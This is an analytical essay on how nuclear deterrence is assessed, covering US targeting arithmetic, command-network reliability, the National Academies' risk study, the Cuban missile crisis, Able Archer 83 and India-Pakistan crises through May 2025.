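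Their first step is plausible, and it helps avoid mirror-imaging, the assumption that everyone fears what Americans fear. But knowing what leaders value doesn't show how much of it they must expect to lose before they hold back. The five also warn that failing to put more warheads on existing missiles could, in the worst case, invite an attack. They would need evidence that foreign leaders are watching for that decision and would act on it, but the article offers none.

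### From targets to warheads

Planners turn judgements about what an adversary values into a number of weapons. *The Matrix of Deterrence* (Kristensen, 2001) traces how they did this in declassified studies from the 1990s. A 1991 study used a rule of thumb of 20 warheads for every eight aimpoints, to allow for breakdowns, losses on the ground and enemy defences. At that ratio, 6,000 warheads would cover 2,400 aimpoints, and 1,000 would cover 400.

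The arithmetic is reasonable, but the number of weapons required depends on the length of the target list. If a president decided that threatening half as many targets was enough, the requirement would fall by half, even though nothing had changed in Moscow. Kristensen argues that a credible deterrent could need far fewer weapons if presidents asked for less damage. Planners can reply that they need some standard, and that a force able to destroy the whole list could certainly do terrible harm.

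The main measure in these calculations is *damage expectancy*, the probability that a weapon will do the required damage to its target. It is the product of the probabilities that the weapon survives until launch, works, gets past the defences and any high ground in its path, and then does enough damage. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (2010), part of the Pentagon, published a report calling this kind of calculation largely irrelevant to the problems of deterrence after the Cold War, but Strategic Command was still using it ten years later.

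*Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines US Strategic Command's 2020 instruction for testing weapons, which Hayes's organisation, the Nautilus Institute, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The armed services must separately estimate the chance that a crew will receive a valid order and carry it out in time, but the damage calculation omits this figure. In Hayes's example, a missile has a 90 per cent chance of working and its crew has an 85 per cent chance of receiving the order and acting on it. The combined chance is about 77 per cent, but a planner who looks only at the missile will see a 90 per cent chance of success.

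Recording the two figures separately helps engineers, because a failed radio shouldn't lower the score of a missile they are trying to fix. But a president choosing a strike option needs the combined figure. Hayes also fears that overstated reliability could make presidents more willing to use nuclear weapons. That is possible, but he has no evidence that it has influenced a president this way.

### The network that never lost connection

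In early 2019 General Hyten told Congress that he had never lost connection with the nuclear forces in 27 months in command. He took this as proof of how resilient the command network was, then added, "I really can't effectively explain that to you." Engineers had built the network about 50 years earlier, with many different pathways and structures, and Hyten expected to have to replace it within about a decade.

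Hayes links this remark to one by General Kevin Chilton, who led the command from 2007 to 2011. Chilton said in 2023 that he did not have enough current information to assess the network's robustness. This is weak support, because Chilton had been retired for over a decade. Hyten's admission is stronger evidence, because he was in command when he made it and had staff who examined the network every day.

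The network contains more than 200 separate systems, which helps to explain both halves of Hyten's remark. If one link fails, a message can often take another, so the network may stay connected even though no single person understands all of it. But people who do not know exactly why it works may also not know which faults would disable several links at once, as the failure of a relay station did to Strategic Air Command's lines in 1961.

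The armed services test the network regularly. Twice a year, missile crews go through a whole launch procedure, including turning the keys, and stop just short of firing. Strategic Command also grades the radio link between its airborne command post and the silos. It rates the link satisfactory if it works at least 99 per cent of the time and unacceptable if it works less than 96 per cent of the time.

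These tests take place in peacetime, and in 1987 Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary, explained why their results would not simply apply to a nuclear war. Explosions would disturb the upper atmosphere and block radio signals, aircraft would move in and out of range, and generators would run out of fuel. A communications link might fail in the tenth minute and return in the thirtieth, so a single percentage would mean little. Officers would also improvise, and they cannot fully rehearse this without breaking the rules that prevent unauthorised launches.

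Hyten's record is therefore good evidence that an order would get through at the start of a crisis, when most of the equipment would still be intact, but much weaker evidence of how the network would perform after an attack on it. Strategic Command wants to use artificial intelligence to monitor the network and help officers make decisions, with people remaining in control, but Hayes notes that the 2020 instruction has no measure of how reliable such software is.

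### What Congress's study found

In 2019 Congress ordered an independent study of how the US government assesses the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory that works for the Pentagon, traces the study to a proposal by Martin Hellman. The Pentagon paid for the study, and the 12-member committee that completed it included Scott Sagan and Admiral Richard Mies, a former head of Strategic Command.

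The first report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), sets out seven ways a nuclear war might start. A government might attack to stop a rival growing stronger (preventive), because it expects to be attacked (preemptive), or because a smaller war has grown (escalatory). A third party might draw two nuclear powers into war (catalytic). The other three are accidents, unauthorised launches and decisions based on wrong information. Strategic Command's 2006 method is best suited to the preventive, preemptive and escalatory cases, in which a leader decides whether to attack.

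The committee reviewed methods including game theory, models of missile exchanges and the step-by-step analysis of failures that engineers use for reactors. It concluded that each could help with some questions. All of them are short of evidence, because nuclear war is so rare that analysts must often rely on expert opinion, with its biases. The committee doubted that a single figure for the overall risk would be much use to policymakers. It was more hopeful about narrower questions, such as which of two changes would reduce a particular danger more.

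The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) describes how the US government assesses the risk of nuclear war. The committee found many analyses of specific problems but few of the overall risk. Officials commonly relied on what it called "intelligence-informed leadership judgment", meaning that senior people read the intelligence and decide. The committee accepted that this is quick, which matters in a crisis, but warned that it is prone to bias and groupthink. James Scouras, who edited *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, similarly found that judgements about the reliability of deterrence usually rest on intuition.

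The intelligence also has a gap in the area that matters most for deterrence. Because of long-standing rules on oversight, American intelligence agencies do not analyse how an adversary's behaviour interacts with US plans and choices. They might report that China has moved its mobile missiles out of their bases, for example, without assessing whether an American bomber flight the day before was the reason. Others have to make that connection, and the committee found that no part of the government could yet fully analyse how combined US deterrence efforts might end in nuclear use.

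This makes Richard's claim of daily measurement harder to interpret. Strategic Command hosted the committee in October 2022, seven months after he made the claim. His staff may well have tracked warning signs and compared options every day, which would count as analysis of a specific problem. The committee did not find a sound measure of the overall risk, though his staff may have had one.

The study has limits. The committee did not estimate the risk of nuclear war, and the public version of its second report is shorter than the original, which contained controlled information. The National Academies also caution that their tables of methods, which summarise what agencies told the committee, are incomplete.

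### What other nuclear powers publish

Other governments publish less about method and more about what their forces must be able to do. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Deterrence* (2019) explains how the armed forces contribute to deterrence by the whole British government. Britain's standard for its nuclear force is to keep at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times, as it has since 1969, which its own officials can easily check. The government deliberately does not say exactly when it would fire its nuclear weapons.

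France aims for "strict sufficiency", meaning enough weapons to do damage that any adversary would find unacceptable. Russia's published policy, revised in November 2024, also calls for forces able to do unacceptable damage and lists conditions in which it might use nuclear weapons. India promises massive retaliation that would do unacceptable damage, but only after a nuclear, chemical or biological attack. China says it will never use nuclear weapons first and that it keeps its forces at the minimum level its security requires, but it gives no number. Pakistan has not published a full doctrine, but its officials speak of "full-spectrum deterrence", which includes short-range weapons meant to deter an Indian invasion.

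None of these governments publishes an estimate of how likely deterrence is to hold. "Unacceptable damage" is a foreign leader's judgement rather than a measurement, and that judgement may change if the leader is losing a war.

### Why readiness can be measured and deterrence only inferred

Engineers can learn how reliable a missile is by firing it repeatedly. Richard put the number of Minuteman III test launches at about 300. To use an invented figure, if 285 had succeeded, the true success rate would probably lie between 92 and 98 per cent, as long as the tests resembled real launches. A failed test is also useful, because engineers can look for the fault and try again.

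A crisis that ends without an attack gives a government little evidence of how reliable its threats are. Suppose there is an even chance that an adversary wants to attack and will do so unless American threats prevent it. If the threats work nine times in ten, the chance of no attack is 95 per cent. If they work only half the time, it is still 75 per cent, so this outcome is likely either way. The government cannot repeat the crisis to find out more, and the adversary's leaders may have drawn lessons that make them behave differently next time.

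Better evidence would have to come from the adversary's deliberations. Spies and intercepted messages sometimes reveal these during a crisis, but leaders work hard to hide their intentions and may not know themselves what they would do. Records of the deliberations usually become available much later. In 1991, planners tried to guess what Saddam Hussein would do with his chemical weapons, but American forces did not capture recordings of his private meetings until 2003.

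## What the Cuban crisis and the 1983 war scare show

Historians can now read much of what American, Soviet and Cuban officials said in private during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The crisis began when an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile bases in Cuba, about 90 miles from Florida. It ended when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles and President John F. Kennedy promised not to invade the island. Both men tried hard to avoid nuclear war, but some of the worst dangers came from events that one or both of them didn't know about.

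The evidence is weaker for Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise held in November 1983. Some historians think Soviet commanders feared the exercise was cover for a real attack, while others think the commanders knew it was only an exercise.

### What Kennedy and Khrushchev feared

Khrushchev wanted to offset the American lead in long-range missiles and to protect Cuba, which US-backed exiles had tried to invade in 1961. "Our whole operation was to deter the USA so they don't attack Cuba," he told his colleagues on 22 October, in a passage Vandenbroeck quotes. But he had sent the missiles to Cuba secretly, and a weapon cannot deter an adversary who does not know about it. When the Americans found the missiles, they began preparing the invasion he had hoped to prevent.

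Kennedy feared that Khrushchev would answer an attack on Cuba by seizing West Berlin, and that the fighting would then spread. His military chiefs wanted air strikes followed by an invasion. He chose a naval blockade instead, which gave Khrushchev time to turn his ships round. The blockade still frightened Kennedy, according to his brother Robert, who is quoted in the National Security Archive's *Document Friday* (2010). Robert recalled that Kennedy covered his mouth with his hand and closed his fist when Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told him about the use of depth charges against Soviet submarines.

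Khrushchev was cautious too. He turned back the ships carrying more missiles. On 22 October Moscow told its commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, to resist an invasion without using nuclear weapons, and on 27 October it repeated that he could not use them without permission.

As a secret part of the settlement, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would also remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. The National Security Archive points out that the two leaders' letters to each other do not mention this promise. For about two decades, the public therefore knew only that Khrushchev had backed down under pressure. In terms of the earlier formula, Kennedy had also reduced *S*, the loss Khrushchev expected from holding back, by offering him a safer Cuba and fewer American missiles near his border.

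### Two spy planes on 27 October

On the morning of 27 October, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Khrushchev had not ordered the attack. Cuban gunners had begun firing at low-flying American aircraft, and two Soviet generals who could not reach Pliyev decided to shoot down the U-2.

Kennedy and his advisers had agreed earlier in the week to bomb the missile site responsible if this happened. Several of them now assumed that Moscow had chosen to escalate. Kennedy decided to wait. He could not have known it, but an air strike would have punished Khrushchev for a decision Khrushchev had not made.

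Around noon Washington time, another U-2 strayed over the Soviet Union. Captain Charles Maultsby had flown from Alaska towards the North Pole to collect air samples from Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights made it hard for him to navigate by the stars, and he ended up about 300 miles inside Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters left Alaska to escort him home.

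The American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles because US forces were on alert, and their pilots could physically arm and fire them. The two groups of fighters never met. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the U-2 for a nuclear bomber. Both incidents resemble the accidents that Schelling thought would make a crisis dangerous, since neither leader had chosen the risk.

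### What happened on submarine B-59

That evening, American destroyers forced the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface of the western Atlantic. It was one of four diesel submarines that had left northern Russia on 1 October, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, found that unreliable communications and failing equipment might more than once have led their commanders to consider using these weapons. American forces did not know about this threat.

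Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was aboard B-59. In a 1997 talk translated as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he said the temperature inside the submarines reached about 50 °C, and up to 65 °C near the diesel engines. Carbon dioxide built up, drinking water ran short and sailors fainted. The crews had poor contact with Moscow and learned about the crisis from snatches of American radio broadcasts. They discovered how close war had seemed only after returning home, where an admiral told them, "We did not even expect you to come back alive."

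*U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that on 27 October the US Navy repeatedly dropped small depth charges to signal the submarine B-59 to surface. B-59 came up because its batteries were flat. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower with Arkhipov. Aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above them, shone searchlights in their eyes and fired past the submarine.

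Witnesses disagree about what Savitsky did next, or avoid the question. The table lists the main evidence collected by the National Security Archive (2022).

| Evidence | Where the witness was | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| American ships' logs, 1962 | On the destroyers | The tracking, the practice depth charges and the surfacing |
| The submarine commanders' draft report, December 1962 | On the four submarines | Nothing about an incident on B-59 |
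| Vadim Orlov, head of B-59's radio intercept unit, from 1995 | Below deck | Savitsky ordered the crew to make the nuclear torpedo ready |
| Arkhipov, 1997 | Beside Savitsky | The lights blinded Savitsky, who could have dived and assumed that war had begun |
| Ryurik Ketov, captain of another submarine, 2012 | Not on B-59 | Savitsky called for a dive and the nuclear torpedo, but Arkhipov calmed him down |

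In Ketov's account, a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. Savitsky's order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Two other crew members also said that Savitsky had called for the weapon, but neither was on the conning tower.

Arkhipov was the only eyewitness on the tower to give a public account, and he did not say that Savitsky had ordered a nuclear attack or that he himself had prevented one. He had reasons to keep quiet, since the commanders had hidden the incident for decades and he thought the newspaper that revealed it wanted to discredit the Soviet armed forces. The National Security Archive reasonably takes his remark about what Savitsky "could have" done as an implicit confirmation, but Arkhipov was describing a possibility.

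Neither Arkhipov nor Ketov described a vote, but in the best-known version of the story three officers voted underwater on whether to fire, and only Arkhipov refused. When Orlov's account reached a conference in Havana in 2002, Thomas Blanton, the National Security Archive's director, said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", as reported in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*.

Savitsky probably did panic and call for the torpedo, and Arkhipov probably helped to stop him. How near the crew came to firing is much less certain. Arkhipov quoted standing orders that allowed a captain to use conventional weapons if his submarine was attacked, but he quoted no rule for nuclear ones. The Lawrence newspaper also went too far in calling devastating American retaliation almost certain. A nuclear explosion among American warships would have been a deterrence failure, and Kennedy would have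 faced enormous pressure to respond. But nobody can know what he would have done, since he had already refused to retaliate once that day.

### What an invasion would have met

Soviet nuclear warheads were in Cuba from 4 October to 1 December, and American intelligence never detected them in that time, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). Besides the warheads for missiles that could reach American cities, there were almost 100 for tactical weapons: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets and six bombs for aircraft. American photographs had shown a Luna launcher, but the launcher could also fire conventional rockets.

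American officials also thought about 10,000 Soviet troops were on the island, when there were about 42,000. American planners expected roughly 18,500 casualties in the first ten days of an invasion, assuming nobody used nuclear weapons. The landing force would have come within range of the Soviet tactical weapons, and one Soviet cruise missile unit was assigned to strike the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay.

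Soviet commanders might not have used these weapons. Pliyev had orders not to use them without Moscow's permission, and Colonel Nikolai Beloborodov, who was responsible for the warheads, later said that "only madmen" could unleash a nuclear war. But the generals who shot down Anderson's plane had acted without permission, even though they were not under attack. An invasion would have put far more pressure on local commanders and might have cut their contact with Moscow.

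Kennedy did not know that the Soviet force in Cuba had tactical nuclear warheads. Fear of a wider war made him hold off an invasion, which kept American troops away from those weapons. A president who thought the risk of a wider war was small might have followed his chiefs' advice to invade. The warheads would have done nothing to deter that invasion, because they were hidden, and they could have turned it into a nuclear war.

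### How the three views explain 1962

Khrushchev withdrew when the United States had about eight times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union and overwhelming conventional forces near Cuba, so planners can point to American strength. But Kennedy refused to attack despite this advantage, and he gave up the Jupiter missiles. It is also unclear from the outcome whether Khrushchev was more worried by American missiles or by the army gathering in Florida, because he faced both.

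The Cuban crisis fits Waltz's argument better. Khrushchev retreated from a stronger opponent, but Kennedy was also afraid. Each held back after an incident he could have used as an excuse to escalate.

Those who stress luck argue that fear restrained the two leaders more reliably than it restrained the people under their command. Savitsky did not know how anxious Kennedy was to avoid a clash with a submarine, and Kennedy did not know that Savitsky had a nuclear torpedo. McNamara, who was present for many of the decisions, later rejected the whole idea of crisis management, according to the Cold War International History Project (2024).

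### The exercise in November 1983

Relations between Washington and Moscow were at their worst in years by the autumn of 1983. President Ronald Reagan was building up American forces, and the United States was about to place Pershing II nuclear missiles in West Germany. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was gravely ill.

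Able Archer was an annual rehearsal of how NATO headquarters would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The 1983 scenario began with a Soviet invasion of western Europe and ended in nuclear war. NATO used new message procedures and simulated moving through each stage of alert. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) adds that some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

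The Soviet air force responded more strongly than in earlier years. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, learned on 5 November that Soviet fighter-bomber units in East Germany had gone on alert. He later estimated in a memorandum, printed in the State Department's *Editorial Note* (2021), that at least 108 aircraft might have been armed and ready to take off within 30 minutes. One squadron had asked to leave off its radar-jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight problem. His analysts took this as a sign that its crews were loading real weapons in a combination they had never tried before.

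Perroots advised his commander to watch the situation and not to raise the alert level of American forces. He did not yet know that Soviet air units in Poland were also on alert. An American intelligence report from 2 December stated that these units' preparations had included readying nuclear weapons "for immediate use". Perroots wrote in 1989 that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known this in November.

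### The board that found real alarm

American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent war. The agencies thought Moscow's talk of war was mostly propaganda against the new missiles. Perroots was still unhappy with this conclusion when he retired, and his memorandum led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, to investigate.

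*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990) expresses "little doubt" that the Soviets "were genuinely worried by Able Archer". It draws on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. Soviet units moved nuclear weapons from storage by helicopter. The Soviet air force stopped all flights except intelligence flights from 4 to 10 November 1983, probably to keep more aircraft ready for combat. The Soviets flew more than 36 intelligence flights to look for signs of a NATO attack, significantly more than during earlier Able Archer exercises.

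The board also relied on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain. He described Project RYaN, an intelligence programme set up to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. In 1983 KGB headquarters ordered its officers in NATO countries to report on any such preparations every two weeks, even if they had found nothing. Some officers in London did not believe an attack was coming but sent alarming reports anyway, because Moscow expected them. The board thought these reports increased the fear in Moscow.

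The board's conclusion was more cautious than many accounts of it. The board wrote that the depth of Soviet concern was "difficult to gauge" and that some Soviet forces appeared to be preparing to pre-empt or answer an attack. Pre-empting an attack and answering one are very different intentions, but both require crews to load weapons. The board had not interviewed Soviet officials, and it recommended that the government do so.

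The board mainly criticized the analysts' method. It wanted them to estimate how likely each explanation was and how much harm would follow if they wrongly rejected it. The table does this for the three explanations the board considered, using invented numbers.

| Explanation of Soviet behaviour | Chance that it is right | Harm from wrongly rejecting it | Chance × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda against American policy | 60% | 10 | 6 |
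| A power struggle in the Kremlin | 30% | 10 | 3 |
| Real fear of an American first strike | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |

The least likely explanation deserves the most attention here. Even if its chance fell to 1 per cent, the last figure would be 10, still the highest in the table. However, a government could exploit this method by pretending to be afraid. Reagan considered that possibility, according to his former national security adviser, Robert McFarlane. But some precautions have almost no drawbacks. The White House had already kept Reagan and other senior leaders out of Able Archer to make it look less like preparation for war.

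### The case against a war scare

The historian Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that the board and many later writers relied too heavily on Western sources and on Gordievsky. Miles used the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies, the available Soviet records, and interviews with Soviet officials.

These sources give a much calmer picture. East German military intelligence knew the script of the exercise in advance and wrote that the nuclear phase did not reflect NATO's real view of the world. Czechoslovak intelligence gave Able Archer little more than a page in its report on that autumn's manoeuvres. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers listened to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order to fire.

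Miles describes RYaN as a research project that was far from ready. A month before Able Archer, the head of KGB foreign intelligence said the central decisions about it still had to be made. The KGB and its allies were still arguing about which warning signs to include, and did not settle on a final list of 292 until 1986.

The records of the Politburo, the committee of top Soviet leaders, are the best evidence that there was no serious danger of attack. The Politburo held an emergency meeting the day after the Korean airliner was shot down, but at its first meeting after Able Archer it discussed only domestic affairs. Soviet doctrine required the Politburo's involvement in a pre-emptive strike, but Mikhail Gorbachev, a member at the time, said the exercise never came to its attention.

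Miles's explanation of the air force alert is less convincing. Soviet officials told interviewers that some units had taken precautions because of NATO's manoeuvres and the national holiday on 7 November. Miles adds that the alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise entered its nuclear phase. He argues that commanders who feared a hidden attack would have wanted their aircraft ready then. But the American intelligence report that Perroots cited dated the alert in Poland from 2 to 11 November, and the board thought that it had ended by the 11th. If those dates are right, Soviet crews stayed ready until the exercise was over.

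Gordievsky's reliability does not settle the matter either, because the evidence for the air force alert does not depend on him. He knew nothing about the alert, which American intelligence discovered independently. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, then a deputy chief of the Soviet General Staff and one of Miles's own witnesses, dismissed Gordievsky by saying that the General Staff would not have shared such secrets with a KGB officer. But it might not have shared them with East German or Czechoslovak officers either, which would leave a gap in Miles's evidence. The KGB's archives in Moscow also remain largely closed, so historians cannot check everything that its headquarters believed.

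Newer documents have not settled the argument. The National Security Archive (2025) published an undated CIA study in which analysts did not know how far the war scare reflected "a real fear of imminent nuclear war" and how far Soviet officials had used it for their own ends. The Archive also highlighted a complaint in a Soviet military article of February 1984 that NATO's exercises had become hard to tell apart from preparations for a real attack. The complaint could be sincere, but officers who wanted a larger budget would also have had reason to make it. The State Department has removed Perroots's memorandum from its official history.

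The available evidence suggests that part of the Soviet air force took unusual precautions, some of them nuclear, but that Soviet political leaders did not consider attacking. Historians do not know whether the officers who ordered the precautions thought an attack was likely or were just being careful.

### Which conclusions survive

In 1962, American sailors harassed a submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear weapon, and its blinded captain, Savitsky, could not easily call Moscow. This was dangerous even if Savitsky never mentioned his torpedo. Kennedy feared war, but he could not guard against a danger that nobody had told him about. The broader claim that one man saved the world depends on details that no eyewitness confirmed.

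We can also be confident that fear restrained both leaders in 1962. Their private words and their decisions both support this, as does the secret deal over the Jupiter missiles, in which Kennedy accepted a political risk to avoid a war. But the crisis cannot show that such restraint would have survived a nuclear explosion at sea or on a Cuban beach.

Able Archer is weaker evidence for every side. If Miles is right, nobody in Moscow considered attacking, so the episode was neither a narrow escape nor a success for deterrence. If the board is right, Soviet commanders prepared for war and still waited, which supports those who trust fear to restrain leaders. Planners can credit Perroots's professional judgement, and critics can answer that he lacked half the evidence when he made it. He lacked it on either reading, but that would have mattered much less if the Soviet alert was routine caution.

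Reagan came to suspect that the Soviet fear was genuine. After reading intelligence on the war scare, he wrote, "Maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat" (quoted in National Security Archive, 2013), and he wanted to discuss it with Soviet leaders face to face. Kennedy and Khrushchev had drawn a similar lesson in 1963, when they set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. The line made it easier for leaders to reassure each other in a crisis, but it would not have helped a submarine captain who could barely reach his own headquarters.

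## What crises since 1999 show

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. A year later their soldiers were fighting in the mountains of Kashmir, which both countries claim, and the two countries have had five more armed crises since then. Neither has used a nuclear weapon, so by that narrow standard deterrence has held every time, but it did not stop them from bombing each other's air bases in May 2025.

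*Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Sood, 2026) recounts these crises from an Indian point of view, and *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Yusuf and Zeb, 2026) from a Pakistani one. Rakesh Sood is a retired Indian ambassador, and Moeed Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser from 2019 to 2022. Sood disagrees with Yusuf and Zeb about which side came out ahead, but all three think outsiders exaggerate how close India and Pakistan came to nuclear war. Their agreement is some evidence for that claim, although each side has an interest in presenting its own government as responsible.

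### Kargil and the stability-instability paradox

In the spring of 1999 Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, the ceasefire line that divides Kashmir, and occupied heights near the town of Kargil. From there they could threaten the road to Indian forces in Ladakh. Pakistan said the intruders were Kashmiri militants, but Indian intelligence intercepted a telephone call in which Pakistan's army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, discussed the operation with his chief of staff. India attacked uphill and used its air force, but ordered its pilots not to cross the line. Hundreds of soldiers died on both sides.

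On 30 May Pakistan's foreign secretary said the country would "not hesitate to use any weapon in our arsenal". Two days later a spokesman denied that this meant nuclear weapons. Bruce Riedel, a White House official at the time, later wrote that American intelligence had seen signs of Pakistan preparing its nuclear weapons. Musharraf denied this. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington in July to ask for support. President Clinton told him to withdraw the troops, and the fighting ended on 26 July.

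Deterrence did not prevent this war and may have encouraged it. In the 1960s the American political scientist Glenn Snyder described what scholars now call the *stability-instability paradox*. If two governments are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each can more safely risk a small conventional one.

A variant of the earlier formula illustrates this. Suppose a government values the gains from a limited attack at 20 and the loss from a nuclear war at 1,000. The attack is worth trying only if its chance of causing nuclear war is below 20/1,020, or about 2 per cent. If both sides have vulnerable forces and nervous commanders, that chance might be 5 per cent, and the government holds back. If their forces are secure and the chance is only 0.5 per cent, the government attacks.

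Even if the paradox holds, secure forces can reduce the overall risk of nuclear war. In this example, they cut the chance that a limited war turns nuclear from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, so the total risk falls unless they also make limited wars about ten times as common.

Kargil only partly fits the stability-instability paradox. Sood writes that Pakistan used its nuclear weapons as "strategic immunity" while it tried to change the border. But Pakistan also benefits when foreigners fear that a crisis will turn nuclear, because the United States then steps in to restrain India. Pakistan's army therefore needs the actual danger to be small but Washington to believe it is large. India and Pakistan had also fought three wars before 1998, so neither needed nuclear weapons to start another. The weapons better explain why the later fighting stayed limited.

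### How India's replies grew

After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India and Pakistan massed nearly a million soldiers along their border. General Khalid Kidwai, who ran Pakistan's nuclear programme, told two visiting Italian physicists that his country might use its nuclear weapons if India seized a large part of Pakistan's territory, destroyed a large part of its army or air force, strangled its economy or destabilised it politically.

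India did not invade. Its national security adviser, Brajesh Mishra, later said he had been fairly certain that Pakistan would threaten nuclear use if Indian troops crossed the border, though he thought actual use was "uncertain, perhaps doubtful". This fits Waltz's view that even a doubtful threat deters. But India's army had taken over a month to mobilise, and Pakistan was ready by then. The United States was also pressing both governments to stand down.

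India also held back after gunmen from Pakistan killed 174 people in Mumbai in 2008. Some of the people Sood spoke to in Delhi attributed India's restraint to Pakistan's willingness to use nuclear weapons first. Others said that India could not hit the organisers without killing bystanders, and that it expected more from American pressure on Pakistan than from a strike.

From 2016 onwards India did retaliate, and each time it used more force. The table draws on both histories.

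| Crisis | What India did | What Pakistan did | Nuclear signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargil, 1999 | Drove out the intruders without crossing the line | Denied that its army was involved | A vague threat, soon withdrawn |
| 2001–02 | Mobilised but did not attack | Mobilised too | Missile tests and Kidwai's four conditions |
| Mumbai, 2008 | Did not attack | Arrested militant leaders | None of note |
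| Uri, 2016 | Sent raiding parties across the line for one night | Denied that the raids had happened | None |
| Balakot, 2019 | Bombed a site beyond Kashmir | Sent aircraft into Indian Kashmir | A meeting of Pakistan's nuclear command, and rumours on both sides |
| May 2025 | Struck militant headquarters, then airfields | Struck Indian air bases | Pakistan reportedly called a nuclear command meeting, then dropped it |

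The 2019 crisis began on 14 February, when a suicide bomber killed more than 40 Indian paramilitary troops in Kashmir. Twelve days later, Indian jets bombed what India called a militant training camp at Balakot, in undisputed Pakistani territory. India claimed to have killed more than 350 militants. Yusuf and Zeb say that satellite images showed little damage except to vegetation. Pakistani aircraft responded the next day and, according to Yusuf and Zeb, deliberately dropped their weapons about 500 yards from Indian military targets. In the air battle that followed, Pakistan shot down an Indian jet and captured its pilot.

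Pakistan then publicised a meeting of its National Command Authority, the body that decides on nuclear use. India reportedly prepared to fire conventional missiles if Pakistan did not return the pilot. Officials on each side told the Americans that the other was readying nuclear weapons. Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, wrote that his staff needed a few hours to convince each government "that neither side was preparing for nuclear war". Sood suspects some exaggeration. Yusuf and Zeb say that Pakistani leaders never believed India would put nuclear warheads on its missiles.

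Pakistan released the pilot, and both governments claimed success. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said his threats had forced the release, and his government boasted that it had called Pakistan's nuclear bluff. Pakistan called the release a peace gesture. Yusuf and Zeb argue that full-spectrum deterrence, which is meant to discourage conventional attacks of every size, stopped India from going further. It did not prevent the bombing of Balakot, but it may have discouraged a larger attack.

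### The four days of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam in Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Early on 7 May, India struck nine sites in 25 minutes, including the headquarters of two militant groups in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland. It then told the Pakistani army that the operation was over unless Pakistan escalated. India said it had killed a hundred terrorists. Pakistan said that 31 civilians had died and that it had shot down five Indian aircraft. India denied the shootdowns at the time but later admitted losing some aircraft.

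Both sides fired drones and missiles over the next three nights. Pakistan said it had struck 26 targets in India to "reestablish deterrence". On the morning of 10 May, India hit nine Pakistani airfields, including Nur Khan, near the capital. *The Nuclear Edge*, an Indian opinion column in The Citizen, counts Nur Khan among the bases that matter to Pakistan's nuclear arsenal.

Pakistani officers could have mistaken a strike on such a base for the start of an attempt to disarm them, and leaders who think they are about to be disarmed have little to lose by firing first. India limited the danger. The Wire's *South Asia's Nuclear Restraint Persists* notes that Indian missiles cratered runways but did not hit nuclear facilities, which a 1988 agreement between the two countries protects. India and Pakistan also keep their nuclear weapons several steps from being ready to launch, while the United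 States and Russia have missiles they can launch within minutes. That leaves India and Pakistan more time to correct a mistake, such as the missile that India accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022.

Observers disagree about whether Pakistan made a nuclear threat. BBC's *How real is the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan?* describes Pakistan's announcement of a National Command Authority meeting as a calculated reminder of its nuclear arsenal. Pakistan's defence minister said on 10 May that no meeting had taken place. Yusuf and Zeb write that the prime minister had called one and then cancelled it, and they see no notable nuclear signalling during the crisis. Such an announcement is easy to make and can alarm Washington even if the meeting never takes place.

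Who brought about the ceasefire is also disputed. On 8 May the US vice-president, JD Vance, called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". A day later he warned Modi of a dramatic escalation, after the United States picked up what officials called alarming intelligence. According to Yusuf and Zeb, Secretary of State Marco Rubio then told each side that the other would stop if it did. President Trump announced the ceasefire before either government, and has since said many times that he prevented a nuclear war. Pakistan thanked him, but India insists that the two armies settled the matter by telephone without American help. The calls from Washington are well documented, but Trump's claim to have prevented a nuclear war depends on intelligence that his administration has not published.

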